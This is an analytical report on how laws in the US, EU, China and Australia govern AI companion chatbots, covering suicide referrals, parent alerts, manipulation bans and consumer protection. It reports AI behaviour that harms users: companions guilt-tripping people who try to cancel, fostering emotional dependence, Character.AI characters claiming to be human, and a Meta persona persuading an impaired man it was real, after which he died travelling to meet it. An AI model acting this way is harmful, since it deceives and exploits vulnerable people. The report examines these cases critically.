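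There is no agreed standard for how a chatbot should reply to a user who mentions suicide or self-harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated model met the company's own standard in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. Software scored the replies. When clinicians judged replies on suicide and other mental health subjects, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

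### When the user says no

Most tests stop once the chatbot has recommended a helpline. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) continued past that point, using 2,550 scripted conversations run in September 2026 with 17 general-purpose chatbots from eight companies. In each conversation, a simulated user disclosed a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide or an intention to act. The user then declined each recommendation of outside help, up to ten times, before changing the subject to medieval history. A language model judged whether each reply still recommended a person or service outside the chat.

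The chatbots gave a referral in every conversation, and in 99.7% of conversations it came in the first reply. They differed widely in how long they kept recommending help when it was refused. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals out of ten. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after one refusal in at least half of their conversations. For all five chatbots tested in two versions, the newer version stopped sooner.

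Repeating a referral doesn't necessarily help the user, though. After the change of subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies. The four Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply to a refusal but rarely mentioned outside help again. The chatbots asked what was stopping the user from seeking help in only 173 (2%) of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help.

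The chatbots that stopped referring sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support (a correlation of −0.80). When the user preferred to keep talking to Claude Opus 5, it replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere", and asked about the user's safety. That reply may comfort someone in distress, but it also substitutes the chatbot for the people it had just recommended. From July 2027, Adam's Law will require operators to take reasonable measures to keep a companion from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, so they might have to prevent such a reply.

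How severe the disclosure was made less difference than which chatbot the user chose. Users who had expressed an intention to act got an average of 1.26 more rounds of referral than those with a passive wish to be dead, and the odds that the chatbot would return to the referral after the subject changed were about ten times as high.

Nepal and colleagues tested the models without the extra instructions and filters that a companion app may add, and their simulated user gave the same stock refusals every time. They don't claim to know how often a chatbot should repeat itself. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, which, if correct, suggests that repetition alone is not enough.

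The laws barely address what a chatbot must do when a user declines help. In New York, California and Hawaii, a chatbot may comply by giving the helpline's number once and then dropping the subject. Oregon requires operators to use clinical best practices to plan a further response, but only for a user who "continues to express" suicidal or self-harming thoughts. Someone who just says "no thanks" may not meet that condition. Colorado and Georgia also require escalation for repeated or severe signs of crisis.

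A California bill, AB 1988, proposed a much stronger form of escalation. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, if a user credibly expressed a crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the case. This would prevent the chatbot from making things worse, but it could be dangerous to leave a suicidal person without a reply unless the moderator answered within minutes.

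### From a referral to a call

A referral helps only if the user contacts the helpline and the helpline helps them. There is reasonable evidence that calling helps. Studies of crisis lines have generally found callers less distressed at the end of a call than at the start. Few of these studies had a comparison group, partly because researchers can't ethically stop suicidal people from calling.

There is much less evidence that a referral leads to a call. Nepal and colleagues cite research in which only a minority of people who saw helpline details while searching online about suicide then called. They also cite findings that programmes to encourage help-seeking improved people's attitudes but not, on average, their behaviour, and that people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. This evidence is all indirect, and no published study appears to have counted how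 many chatbot users call a helpline after a referral.

Operators could fill this gap fairly easily. An app could show some users the helpline's number and others a button that calls it, then compare how many in each group get through. Every user would still receive a referral. The button is close to the direct connection that Adam's Law offers as an alternative to alerting a parent. It seems likely to get more users through than a number, which a distressed 15-year-old would have to copy out.

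### False alarms among a million children

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company claimed a billion weekly users in September 2026, and at that rate about 1.5 million of them would have such conversations each week. The estimate covers users of all ages, and the rate among children on a companion app could be quite different.

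Suppose it is the same, and 1,000,000 children use an app in a given week. Suppose also that the detector catches 90% of those at risk and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Both rates are illustrative.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Children | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |

Only about 12% of the alerts (1,350 of 11,335) are right, even though the detector wrongly flags just 1% of children who are not at risk. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the children who are not at risk, there would be about 999 false alarms and 57% of alerts would be right.

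A false alarm can still be useful, since a child with no plan to harm herself may be miserable and glad of a helpline's number. Referring 1,350 children at risk to a helpline justifies 9,985 unnecessary notices, because anyone who doesn't need the notice can ignore it. A message to a parent is much harder to take back. An operator should therefore set a low threshold for showing the helpline and a much higher one for alerting a parent.

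### Telling a parent

Under Adam's Law, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm must alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's, offer the child a direct helpline connection, or do both. If it alerts the parent, it must also tell the child. It must warn children with linked accounts beforehand that a parent could be alerted. This warning is fair to them, but it may lead some to stop confiding in the chatbot, or to confide in one with no link to a parent.

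ChatGPT can already send alerts to parents, but recent tests suggest that these seldom work as parents would expect. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. ChatGPT also failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers considered warranted, a far higher share than in the study by Nepal and colleagues, perhaps because that study used plainer statements of suicidal thoughts. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media and takes money from philanthropy and the AI industry.

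Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. We can't calculate a failure rate from these figures because some of the prompts may not have warranted an alert. Waiting for a pattern before alerting parents would reduce false alarms, but the parents of a child who mentions suicide once, in her first week on the app, may be the ones who most need to know.

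Alerting a parent can endanger some children. A 14-year-old might tell a companion that she wants to die because her father hits her, and the linked account might be his. California tells operators not to alert a parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child, but an operator won't know about the violence unless she mentions it. Nor will it know that a boy's parents would throw him out if they learned why he was unhappy, unless he says so. When an operator knows nothing about the home, connecting the child to a helpline is safer than alerting a parent, although it depends on the child using the helpline.

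A later duty in the same law has no such exception. If an operator knows from a child's conversations with the chatbot that she has seriously self-harmed, it must notify a parent "if practicable", according to the text on GovBuddy. A court might decide that alerting a violent father is not practicable, but the legislature should have repeated the exception.

ChatGPT offers adults an alternative that might suit teenagers too. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how a user can nominate another adult, who must agree to the role. If the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour, and any message they send gives the general reason without quoting the chat. With a similar option, a 15-year-old could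 name an aunt or a school counsellor. Adam's Law doesn't require this option or limit how much of a child's conversation a parent alert may reveal.

### Reviewers and the police

Human review would make alerts more accurate but reduce privacy. Suppose reviewers in the example dismissed 90% of the false alarms and 5% of the true ones. They would send about 2,281 alerts, 56% of them correct, but they would also read the private conversations of 9,985 children who were not at risk. At five minutes per case, review would take about 945 hours a week, or the work of roughly 24 full-time staff. A large company can afford that more easily than the maker of a small companion app.

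An alert to the police carries greater risks than one to a relative. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research warning that automated suicide detection on social media can lead to confrontations with police or unnecessary involuntary hospitalisation. The paper examined 27 public documents from six American AI companies and found that no company disclosed the specific facts that would lead it to contact the authorities, or whether it would tell the user afterwards. None of the four states' crisis provisions requires a call to the police. If an operator sent the police the unreviewed alerts in the example, nearly nine in ten visits would be to a child who was not at risk.

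### What the yearly reports will count

California, Oregon and Hawaii will require operators to report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year. This count is a weak measure of safety. In the example, the operator makes 11,335 referrals in a week if each flagged child gets one. A rival with the same users would make about 1,749 if its detector caught half of those at risk and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest. The counts alone would not show that the first operator reached 600 more children at risk, or that it sent about 9,000 more unnecessary notices.

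The number of users who went on to contact a helpline would be more informative. California and Hawaii limit the official report to the items listed in their laws, which don't include this number, so an operator that had measured it could not include it. Oregon forbids only information that identifies individuals.

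## The EU AI Act and other rules outside the United States

The European Union has no law specifically about companion chatbots. They fall under the AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that the EU adopted in 2024, and under older laws on personal data, consumer rights and toys. The AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that offer an AI system in the EU. Most of the relevant duties fall on the "provider", the company that places the system on the market under its own name. For a companion app, that is normally the operator.

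Suppose an American company offers Europeans a companion app called Mira. Mira remembers earlier chats and pleads with users who try to cancel their subscriptions. During voice calls, the app infers users' moods from their tone of voice. One user is a lonely 58-year-old man, and another is a 13-year-old girl who entered a false date of birth.

### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has banned harmful manipulation since February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions for the ban to apply. An authority has to establish all four, along with a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm.

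| Condition | Applied to Mira |
|---|---|
| A company places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | Clearly met |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The pleas probably count as manipulative if they play on users' guilt or loneliness |
| The technique is meant to distort behaviour materially, or has that effect | The man must be much less able to make an informed decision, and so do something he would not otherwise have done, such as keep paying |
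| The changed behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Hard to show |

The Commission interprets "purposefully" broadly, so the ban can cover manipulative replies that nobody at the company wanted. A model can learn such replies from its training data, or because people rated them highly during training. An operator has a defence if the manipulation is incidental and the operator took appropriate precautions, but a company that never tested how Mira responds to a cancellation could hardly claim that defence.

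Telling the man that Mira is an AI makes deception less likely, but it doesn't guarantee the app is legal. The Commission accepts that some techniques may still distort people's behaviour after they have read a notice, and that people can be aware of an attempt to influence them but unable to resist it.

Two examples in the Commission's guidelines show how much the ban depends on harm. In the first, which the Commission gives as an example of psychological harm under the ban, a companion app uses human traits and emotional cues to make its users emotionally dependent. This encourages addiction-like behaviour and could lead to suicidal behaviour. In the second, which the Commission considers outside the ban, a companion app uses human traits and emotion-sensing software to keep its users more engaged, but does nothing likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. The two apps could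 have nearly identical features, so a regulator would need evidence about their users to tell them apart.

That evidence is thin. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warmer chatbot made people sadder about saying goodbye but did not measurably change their emotional health. An authority would therefore struggle to prove that Mira's warmth alone causes significant harm. It would have a better case if Mira had talked a suicidal user out of seeking help. Authorities don't have to wait for an injury, and they can consider how many people a practice affects, how vulnerable those people are and whether the harm is reversible. But the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, because violations carry the AI Act's highest fines.

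The maximum fine under the AI Act is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. If Mira's operator is a small company with a turnover of €20 million, it could be fined at most €1.4 million.

### Whether loneliness counts

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. But an authority does not have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, because the law assumes people in these groups are less able to protect themselves.

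Loneliness alone does not count as a vulnerability under this ban. The European Commission reasons that anyone can be lonely, so loneliness is not a specific social or economic situation like extreme poverty or membership of an ethnic minority. It adds that the general ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) may still cover the exploitation of lonely people. The 58-year-old therefore depends on that general ban, even though his loneliness may be what makes Mira's pleas effective.

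A lonely person may qualify because of age or disability. The guidelines mention the isolation of many older people as a factor that can make manipulation more effective, so an authority could probably use Article 5(1)(b) to protect an isolated 85-year-old woman with declining memory. A long-term mental illness may count as a disability. A 58-year-old man with no diagnosis who simply has nobody to talk to does not fit any of the protected groups.

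The European Commission's examples of AI that exploits children's vulnerabilities include a system that simulates human emotional responses in a way that fosters unhealthy attachment and distorts children's understanding of real relationships. Another example is a game that uses unpredictable, personalised rewards to encourage compulsive play, much like the slot machines in the companion app Linky. A third is a toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture.

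The Commission recommends precaution when the harm to children is uncertain, since a risk acceptable for adults may not be acceptable for children. This should make the ban easier to enforce in the girl's case than in the man's, although the ban still applies only if significant harm is reasonably likely. A false birth date would not necessarily protect the operator, because the ban also covers unintended effects and any operator can foresee that some children will lie about their age.

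### Telling users that Mira is an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with an AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) expressly include AI companions and robotic pets among the systems covered.

A provider can omit the notice only if a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. This test resembles California's test for adults, but the Commission interprets the EU exception much more strictly. There must be almost no doubt that the user is dealing with a machine, and a provider can't rely on the exception if the system may be used by children, older people or people with disabilities to whom this is less obvious. Even an app that advertises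 an "AI girlfriend" therefore probably needs a notice in the EU.

A sentence in the terms and conditions or a vague word such as "assistant" is not enough notice. If children may use the app, the notice must be easy for them to understand. Mira must also disclose that it is an AI when a user asks, or when the conversation suggests the user is confused about it.

One prominent notice is enough for most chatbots, but the Commission thinks periodic reminders are "likely to be necessary" for companions because users may become emotionally attached or dependent. Rauh and colleagues also doubted that a single warning was enough for apps designed for long and intimate use. The Commission's guidelines set no interval, so an operator could reasonably start with New York's three hours. The Commission also warns that people stop noticing repeated banners. In the experiments on disclosure, a plain AI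 label hardly changed a chatbot's influence, so the reminders may satisfy the law without making users less attached.

These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means. An operator that ignored the advice on reminders would not automatically break the law, but it would have to persuade an authority that its users remained aware they were talking to an AI.

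Article 50(2) separately requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, sound, images and video, including the selfies that Mira "sends". The mark does little for the man in the chat, who can't see it, but it could help other people identify the pictures as AI-generated if he shares them.

### Whether a companion is high-risk

The AI Act's heaviest duties, which include risk management, checks on training data and human oversight, apply to high-risk systems. Annex III does not list companionship as a high-risk use, so a companion product counts as high-risk only because of some other feature.

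Emotion recognition is one such feature. The AI Act defines it as identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. Mira meets this definition if the app detects sadness in the man's voice, but not if it infers sadness from his typing "I can't stop crying", because typed words are not biometric data. The European Commission confirms that an emotion recognition system remains high-risk even if people use it only in their private lives. A voice model that responds more gently to a shaky voice without labelling the mood is harder to classify.

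The high-risk rules are therefore a poor fit for companion products. Mira's operator could avoid those rules by removing mood detection from voice calls, while keeping the pleas, the memory and the other features that make users attached.

A companion inside a toy can also qualify as high-risk if the AI is the toy itself or a safety component of it, and product law requires an outside body to assess the toy before sale. A chatbot that can tell a four-year-old where to find matches could plausibly count as a safety component, since its failure may endanger a child. But toymakers can often assess their own products if they follow European standards that cover the hazards, so one talking bear might qualify while a similar one does not.

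The EU postponed the high-risk duties in 2026 through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. National Law Review reports that it entered into force on 27 July, days before many of the duties were due to start. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* lists toys among the products with the latest start date. The amendment did not delay the duty to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

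| Rule | Original start | Start after the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling users they face an AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
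| High-risk duties for AI in products such as toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Rauh and colleagues want the EU to add AI services with significant potential to form relationships to Annex III. Operators would then have to assess a companion's safety before release and report serious incidents afterwards. But the Commission can add new uses on its own only within the areas that Annex III already covers, such as biometrics, education and employment. Companionship doesn't clearly fall within any of them, so the EU would probably need to amend the AI Act itself.

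In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents agree.

### Who enforces the AI Act

National market surveillance authorities enforce these parts of the AI Act, on their own initiative or after a complaint. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes this system as highly fragmented and decentralised. Mira's operator might therefore face authorities with different priorities and levels of expertise, although the Commission can intervene when they disagree over a cross-border case.

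As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have penalised a companion app under the AI Act. The best-known European action against one came from a data protection authority and began before the Act existed.

### Italy's case against Replika

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's American operator, Luka, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) after press reports and its own preliminary checks. The Garante's later decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), recounts that Replika did not check users' ages and gave replies unsuitable for children and other vulnerable people. Luka responded by blocking access from Italy, which cut off adults there too, although the order was largely about children.

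In June 2023, the Garante agreed to suspend the order if Luka met six conditions. Luka had to show users an updated privacy policy, add an age gate, stop rejected children from immediately entering a different birth date, and let users easily exercise their data rights. It also had to submit plans for keeping out under-18s and for letting users report inappropriate replies.

Luka said it would lock out a rejected user for 24 hours by recognising the account and placing a cookie in the browser. A 14-year-old could presumably get around this with another browser and a new email address. Luka also described software that looked for users who identified themselves as minors in conversation, but these users only had to confirm their age through the same age gate, where a child could give a false birth date again.

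In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million, a decision it announced the following month in a press release, *AI* (2025). It found that in February 2023 Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did not check users' ages, even though it claimed to exclude minors. It also found that the age checks Luka added later were deficient in several respects. The breaches included failing to build data protection into the product's design, as the GDPR requires, according to *AI*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board.

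The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model. Luka had told the Garante that it used people's reactions to messages, along with snippets of their conversations, after removing names and other identifiers and shuffling the snippets. These steps may not make an intimate conversation anonymous, since a few unusual details about someone's marriage or illness can identify them.

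Luka had also argued that users give explicit consent to the use of sensitive information when they share it spontaneously. If companies could rely on that argument, a lonely person who told a companion a secret would be giving permission to process it.

The fine is not final. The Garante noted that an appeal was pending, and no court appears to have ruled on it by early December 2026. A similar case suggests the appeal could succeed without settling whether Luka protected its users' data. On 18 March 2026, a Rome court cancelled the Garante's €15 million fine against OpenAI, as reported in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*. The court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

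The GDPR generally lets a company with a main establishment in one EU country deal mostly with that country's authority. Luka told the Garante in 2023 that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands. Luka might therefore argue that the Dutch authority should have led the case, but the outcome would depend on what that establishment did and when.

Even so, the Replika case shows how quickly data protection law can work. The Garante restricted the entire service within a day of its urgent order, without having to prove that anyone had become dependent or suffered significant harm. The maximum GDPR fine for breaches of its basic principles is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and this maximum is not reduced for small companies. Mira's operator could therefore face a much larger maximum fine for mishandling the man's conversations than for manipulating him.

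Other companion apps may be vulnerable to similar cases. Rauh and colleagues found that Linky and Nomi claimed the right to use data for "any purpose", which contradicts the GDPR's rule that companies must collect data for specified purposes. Neither app gave users the required information about their rights.

### Consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

Consumer law is more likely to help the lonely man of 58 than the AI Act's bans are. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a commercial decision they otherwise wouldn't. The European Commission points out that an authority doesn't have to show significant harm. If Mira's pleas are likely to stop people from cancelling, the authority can argue that the pleas are aggressive even if the only loss is another month's subscription. This would be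 harder to argue about a plea that only kept the man chatting for another hour on a subscription he had already paid for.

The directive also forbids all advertisements that directly urge children to buy something. A character that asked the 13-year-old to buy it a new dress might break this rule if an authority treated the message as advertising.

EU law also requires companies to describe the main characteristics of a service before a consumer signs a contract. The European Commission considers that a companion app's use of AI may be one of these characteristics, even when that use is obvious in the chat.

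Rauh and colleagues also found that the terms of four of the five apps allowed the operator to change them immediately without telling users. The terms of Replika, Paradot, Linky and Nomi applied the law of California, Singapore or Maryland, or required arbitration there. A German user is unlikely to pursue a €60 refund in Singapore, for example. The researchers consider these clauses incompatible with European consumers' rights.

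The EU's Digital Services Act bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, but the ban applies only to online platforms that publish content from their users. An app with a public marketplace of user-made characters might qualify, but an app that offers only private chat with a companion probably would not, which would leave some of the most intimate companions outside the ban.

The Commission plans to address manipulative online design in a new law, the Digital Fairness Act. It held a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for late 2026. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on the text, so the law is unlikely to take effect for several years. Rauh and colleagues want the act to update the EU's list of unfair terms and practices to cover generative AI. Another suggestion is for independent assessors to rate companions, much as the Euro NCAP programme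 rates cars for safety. A rating could help users and parents compare apps, but the assessors would first need a reliable test of how a companion behaves over months of conversation.

### New rules for toys

The EU's new toy safety regulation will require makers of digitally connected toys to consider risks to children's mental health, which older toy standards overlooked, as well as physical dangers. For example, the manufacturer of a toy bear that becomes "sad" whenever a child puts it down would have to assess how this might affect the child before selling the bear. The regulation entered into force in January 2026 but does not apply until August 2030. Without long-term studies, a manufacturer could still conclude that the risk was small.

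The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will cover the security of connected toys from December 2027. It will apply whether or not a toy counts as a hidden spying device, which was the basis for Germany's ban on the Cayla doll. Rules on how these toys affect a child's mind will apply more than two years later.

### China and Australia

China has addressed dependence more directly. In December 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on AI services that simulate human personalities and interact emotionally with users. The details below come from that draft, and the final rules may differ.

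Under the draft, a service would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and let them leave easily. Operators would also have to watch for signs of extreme emotion and dependence, and intervene when they found them. If a user explicitly threatened suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation. These rules address loneliness and attachment without requiring proof of significant harm, but an operator can detect dependence only by closely monitoring private conversations.

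Children would need a guardian's explicit consent to use emotional companionship services. Guardians could limit a child's time on them, block particular characters and prevent purchases. Operators would have to encourage older users to name an emergency contact, and could not simulate those users' relatives. The ban on simulating relatives would protect a widow from a fraudster's imitation of her son, but could also stop her from choosing to talk to a simulation of her late husband.

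Australia's rules focus on harmful content. Its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registered industry codes in September 2025 that took effect for AI companions in March 2026. Companies whose companions can produce sexually explicit material or content encouraging self-harm must keep it from children, and must check users' ages where the risk is high. A company that breaks the codes can face penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

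The commissioner had already used its information powers in October 2025 to order four companion companies, including the operators of Character.AI and Nomi, to explain how they protected children. Australia's codes would help if Mira started a sexual conversation with the 13-year-old, but they would do much less if it only told her every night that it would be lonely without her.

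## Rules for lonely adults

The strictest duties in the American state laws apply only to users under 18. Legislators can set an age limit because everyone has a birth date, but no document or face scan can show whether someone is lonely. An operator could look for signs in conversations, such as a man writing that nobody has phoned all week, but it would have to analyse every user's private chats. Loneliness can also ease within days, for example when a relative visits. The European Commission leaves ordinary loneliness outside the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerable groups.

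Adults may also choose a companion knowing the risks. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, interviewed 20 adult companion users from Reddit communities in November 2025. Many could describe the dangers of dependence, flattery and lost privacy but kept using their companions. One said of their emotional dependence on ChatGPT, "I am not blind. I see that I am." Another warning would probably do little for this person. But continued use doesn't prove that someone is unable to decide, because many of these users valued what they got from their companions. The study could not include people who had recognised the risks and left.

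### What already covers every adult

New York's 2025 law has no separate rules for minors, as Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025) points out. A 70-year-old therefore gets the same opening notice, three-hour reminder and crisis protocol as a teenager. California's SB 243 gives adults a crisis protocol and a right to sue, but does not always require a notice. Six more states will start requiring three-hour reminders for adults in 2027.

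These duties address suicide and the risk that users mistake the AI for a human, but they do very little for lonely adults who find a companion hard to leave. California and New York limit a companion's pleas, flattery and claims to have feelings only for minors and for users whose age the operator has not established. A 60-year-old woman could therefore lose these protections once she proves her age.

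### Selling relief from loneliness

Consumer protection law can help lonely adults without anyone having to identify them. In January 2025 three advocacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Luka, Replika's operator. One of the groups, Encode, said Replika promised users a girlfriend and therapist who would cure their loneliness. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint Over AI Chatbot* (2025), the complaint alleges that Luka advertised therapeutic benefits without clinical evidence, misstated research and invented customers for its testimonials. Some of these testimonials allegedly displayed real people's social media handles.

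According to *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025), the complaint also alleges that the app's characters sent blurred "romantic" pictures, and that clicking on one brought up an offer of the premium version. Characters allegedly also suggested upgrades at emotionally or sexually charged moments. Replika did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

The advertising claims should be the easiest to pursue. An advertiser needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so the FTC would not have to prove that Replika had made anyone lonelier. The trials offer some support for the claim that people may feel less lonely after a chat, but none for promising a cure. A case over an invented customer in an ad would be even simpler.

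It would be harder to argue that Replika's human-like design deceives people into unhealthy attachments, since most users know it is an AI. Andrew Ferguson, who had just become the FTC's chair, had written in 2024 that regulators should avoid "creating categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses". He was discussing targeted advertising. His objection could also apply to rules against a companion's pleas, but not to rules against false testimonials.

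The FTC does not appear to have announced any action on the Replika complaint by early December 2026. It has also received other complaints. Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP and Partners File FTC Complaint Concerning Mental Health Chat(ter)bots* (2025) argues that mental health chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's services probably break laws that require medical professionals to hold a licence. Both companies tell users in their own terms not to seek medical advice from the chatbots. In March 2026 Truth in Advertising (2026), a consumer group, asked the FTC to investigate Shapes, a companion platform that advertised its AI models as free although more than half required virtual currency. Shapes enrolled buyers of the currency in automatic top-ups and disclosed this only in the fine print.

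### New York's robots for older people

New York State's Office for the Aging also gives older residents a free companion robot called ElliQ. Intuition Robotics, the Israeli company that makes it, designed the talking tabletop device to start conversations, suggest activities and remember what its owner likes. The state had placed more than 300 by September 2023, according to Fortune (2023), and later more than 800, according to Newsday. Case managers choose recipients with a screening tool for social isolation. A public programme can screen people this way because its staff know them, whereas an app usually has only the information a new user types in.

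The state reported a "95% reduction in loneliness". Fortune describes this figure as the share of users who reported a reduction, not the average amount by which loneliness fell. Someone who felt slightly less lonely would count as much as someone whose loneliness had disappeared.

The figure comes from 107 New Yorkers who had owned the robot for at least 30 days, so it leaves out anyone who sent the robot back after a week (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024, *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*). The researchers had ElliQ present a short questionnaire on loneliness, health, mood and quality of life. Some people may have been reluctant to tell a friendly robot that it had not helped.

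The paper gives more detail about an earlier survey of users in several programmes, in which 80% of respondents agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them. Only 173 of the 278 people approached replied, and they had used the robot on more days than those who didn't reply. The share among all 278 would be about 50% if none of the non-respondents felt less lonely, and about 87% if all of them did.

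The paper reports no comparison group for either survey, so the results can't show how many people would have felt better anyway. One New York recipient told Fortune that she had become very depressed after losing her husband of 65 years, and wondered whether she could have coped without ElliQ. It may well have helped her, but grief often eases over several months without a robot. The figures support the conclusion that many people who kept ElliQ liked it and believed it helped, but they don't show how much it reduced loneliness or whether a weekly visit from a volunteer would have worked better.

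Several of the paper's authors work for Intuition Robotics, but it calls for randomised trials. Broadbent told The Robot Report that the next step would be to give half the participants ElliQ and the other half something else. Baycrest, a Canadian centre for older people's care, had already registered a similar trial, in which the comparison group would get its robots later (Veeva). MedPath lists that trial as completed, but the results do not appear to have been published. Such trials are feasible, as Murayama and Takase (2025) showed by running one in Japan. They concluded that social robots can reduce loneliness among older people living at home.

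Claims about ElliQ have meanwhile grown stronger. Small (2026), in *‘She Makes Me Laugh’*, described it as "reducing loneliness by 95%". Intuition Robotics' *In the news* (2024) had explained the 95% by listing how much people used the robot, including more than 30 interactions a day. Frequent use isn't evidence of less loneliness. In Milton and colleagues' survey of young adults, frequent chatbot use was associated with feeling dependent.

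ElliQ also shows how hard it is to tell good companions from bad ones by their features. It remembers personal details and asks about its owner's day without being prompted, so it probably meets New York's legal definition of an AI companion. For someone who rarely starts a conversation, those questions may be the main benefit. But *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites studies in which other people found such robots intrusive, patronising or a threat to their independence.

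### The man who went to meet a chatbot

Reuters reported that a cognitively impaired 76-year-old retiree from New Jersey, who had had a stroke, died in 2025 on his way to meet a chatbot. The chatbot, a flirtatious Meta persona called "Big sis Billie", had told him it was real and invited him to an apartment in New York City.

Rules for children would not have protected him, even if they had banned chatbots from claiming to be human, and New York's notice requirement was not yet in force. Some companions still claim to be human. In November 2026, Phillips published in *The Ticker Tape* the replies of several companion chatbots to the question "Are you human?" One Character.AI character answered, "Yes, I am." Another, playing Oscar Wilde, also said it was human.

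A complete ban would be too broad for adults, since most people who talk to the Wilde character know that Wilde is dead. But a chatbot could briefly break character whenever a user directly asks whether it is human, as the European Commission already expects in its guidelines. This would slightly spoil the game for some users, though it might keep others from making a dangerous mistake.

A ban on inviting users to meet at a real address would be even easier to justify. Adults who enjoy role-play would lose almost nothing, and testers could check compliance without deciding who is lonely or impaired. One death is not enough to estimate how often such invitations mislead people, but the burden is small enough to justify the ban without that estimate.

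### When an operator changes or closes a companion

In February 2023, Luka removed sexually explicit role-play from Replika, the same month that Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, 2026) reports that people who had talked to their companions for months or years called them "cold", "distant" or "a different person". It cites a study of Reddit posts in which users treated the role-play as part of their companion's identity and called its removal a betrayal. In March 2023, Luka let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

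General chatbots can cause similar distress. When OpenAI replaced an older ChatGPT model, one person interviewed by Eom and colleagues described their companion as "being ripped out of my arms". Another spent a stressful week trying to recover a companion after an update to the app Kindroid.

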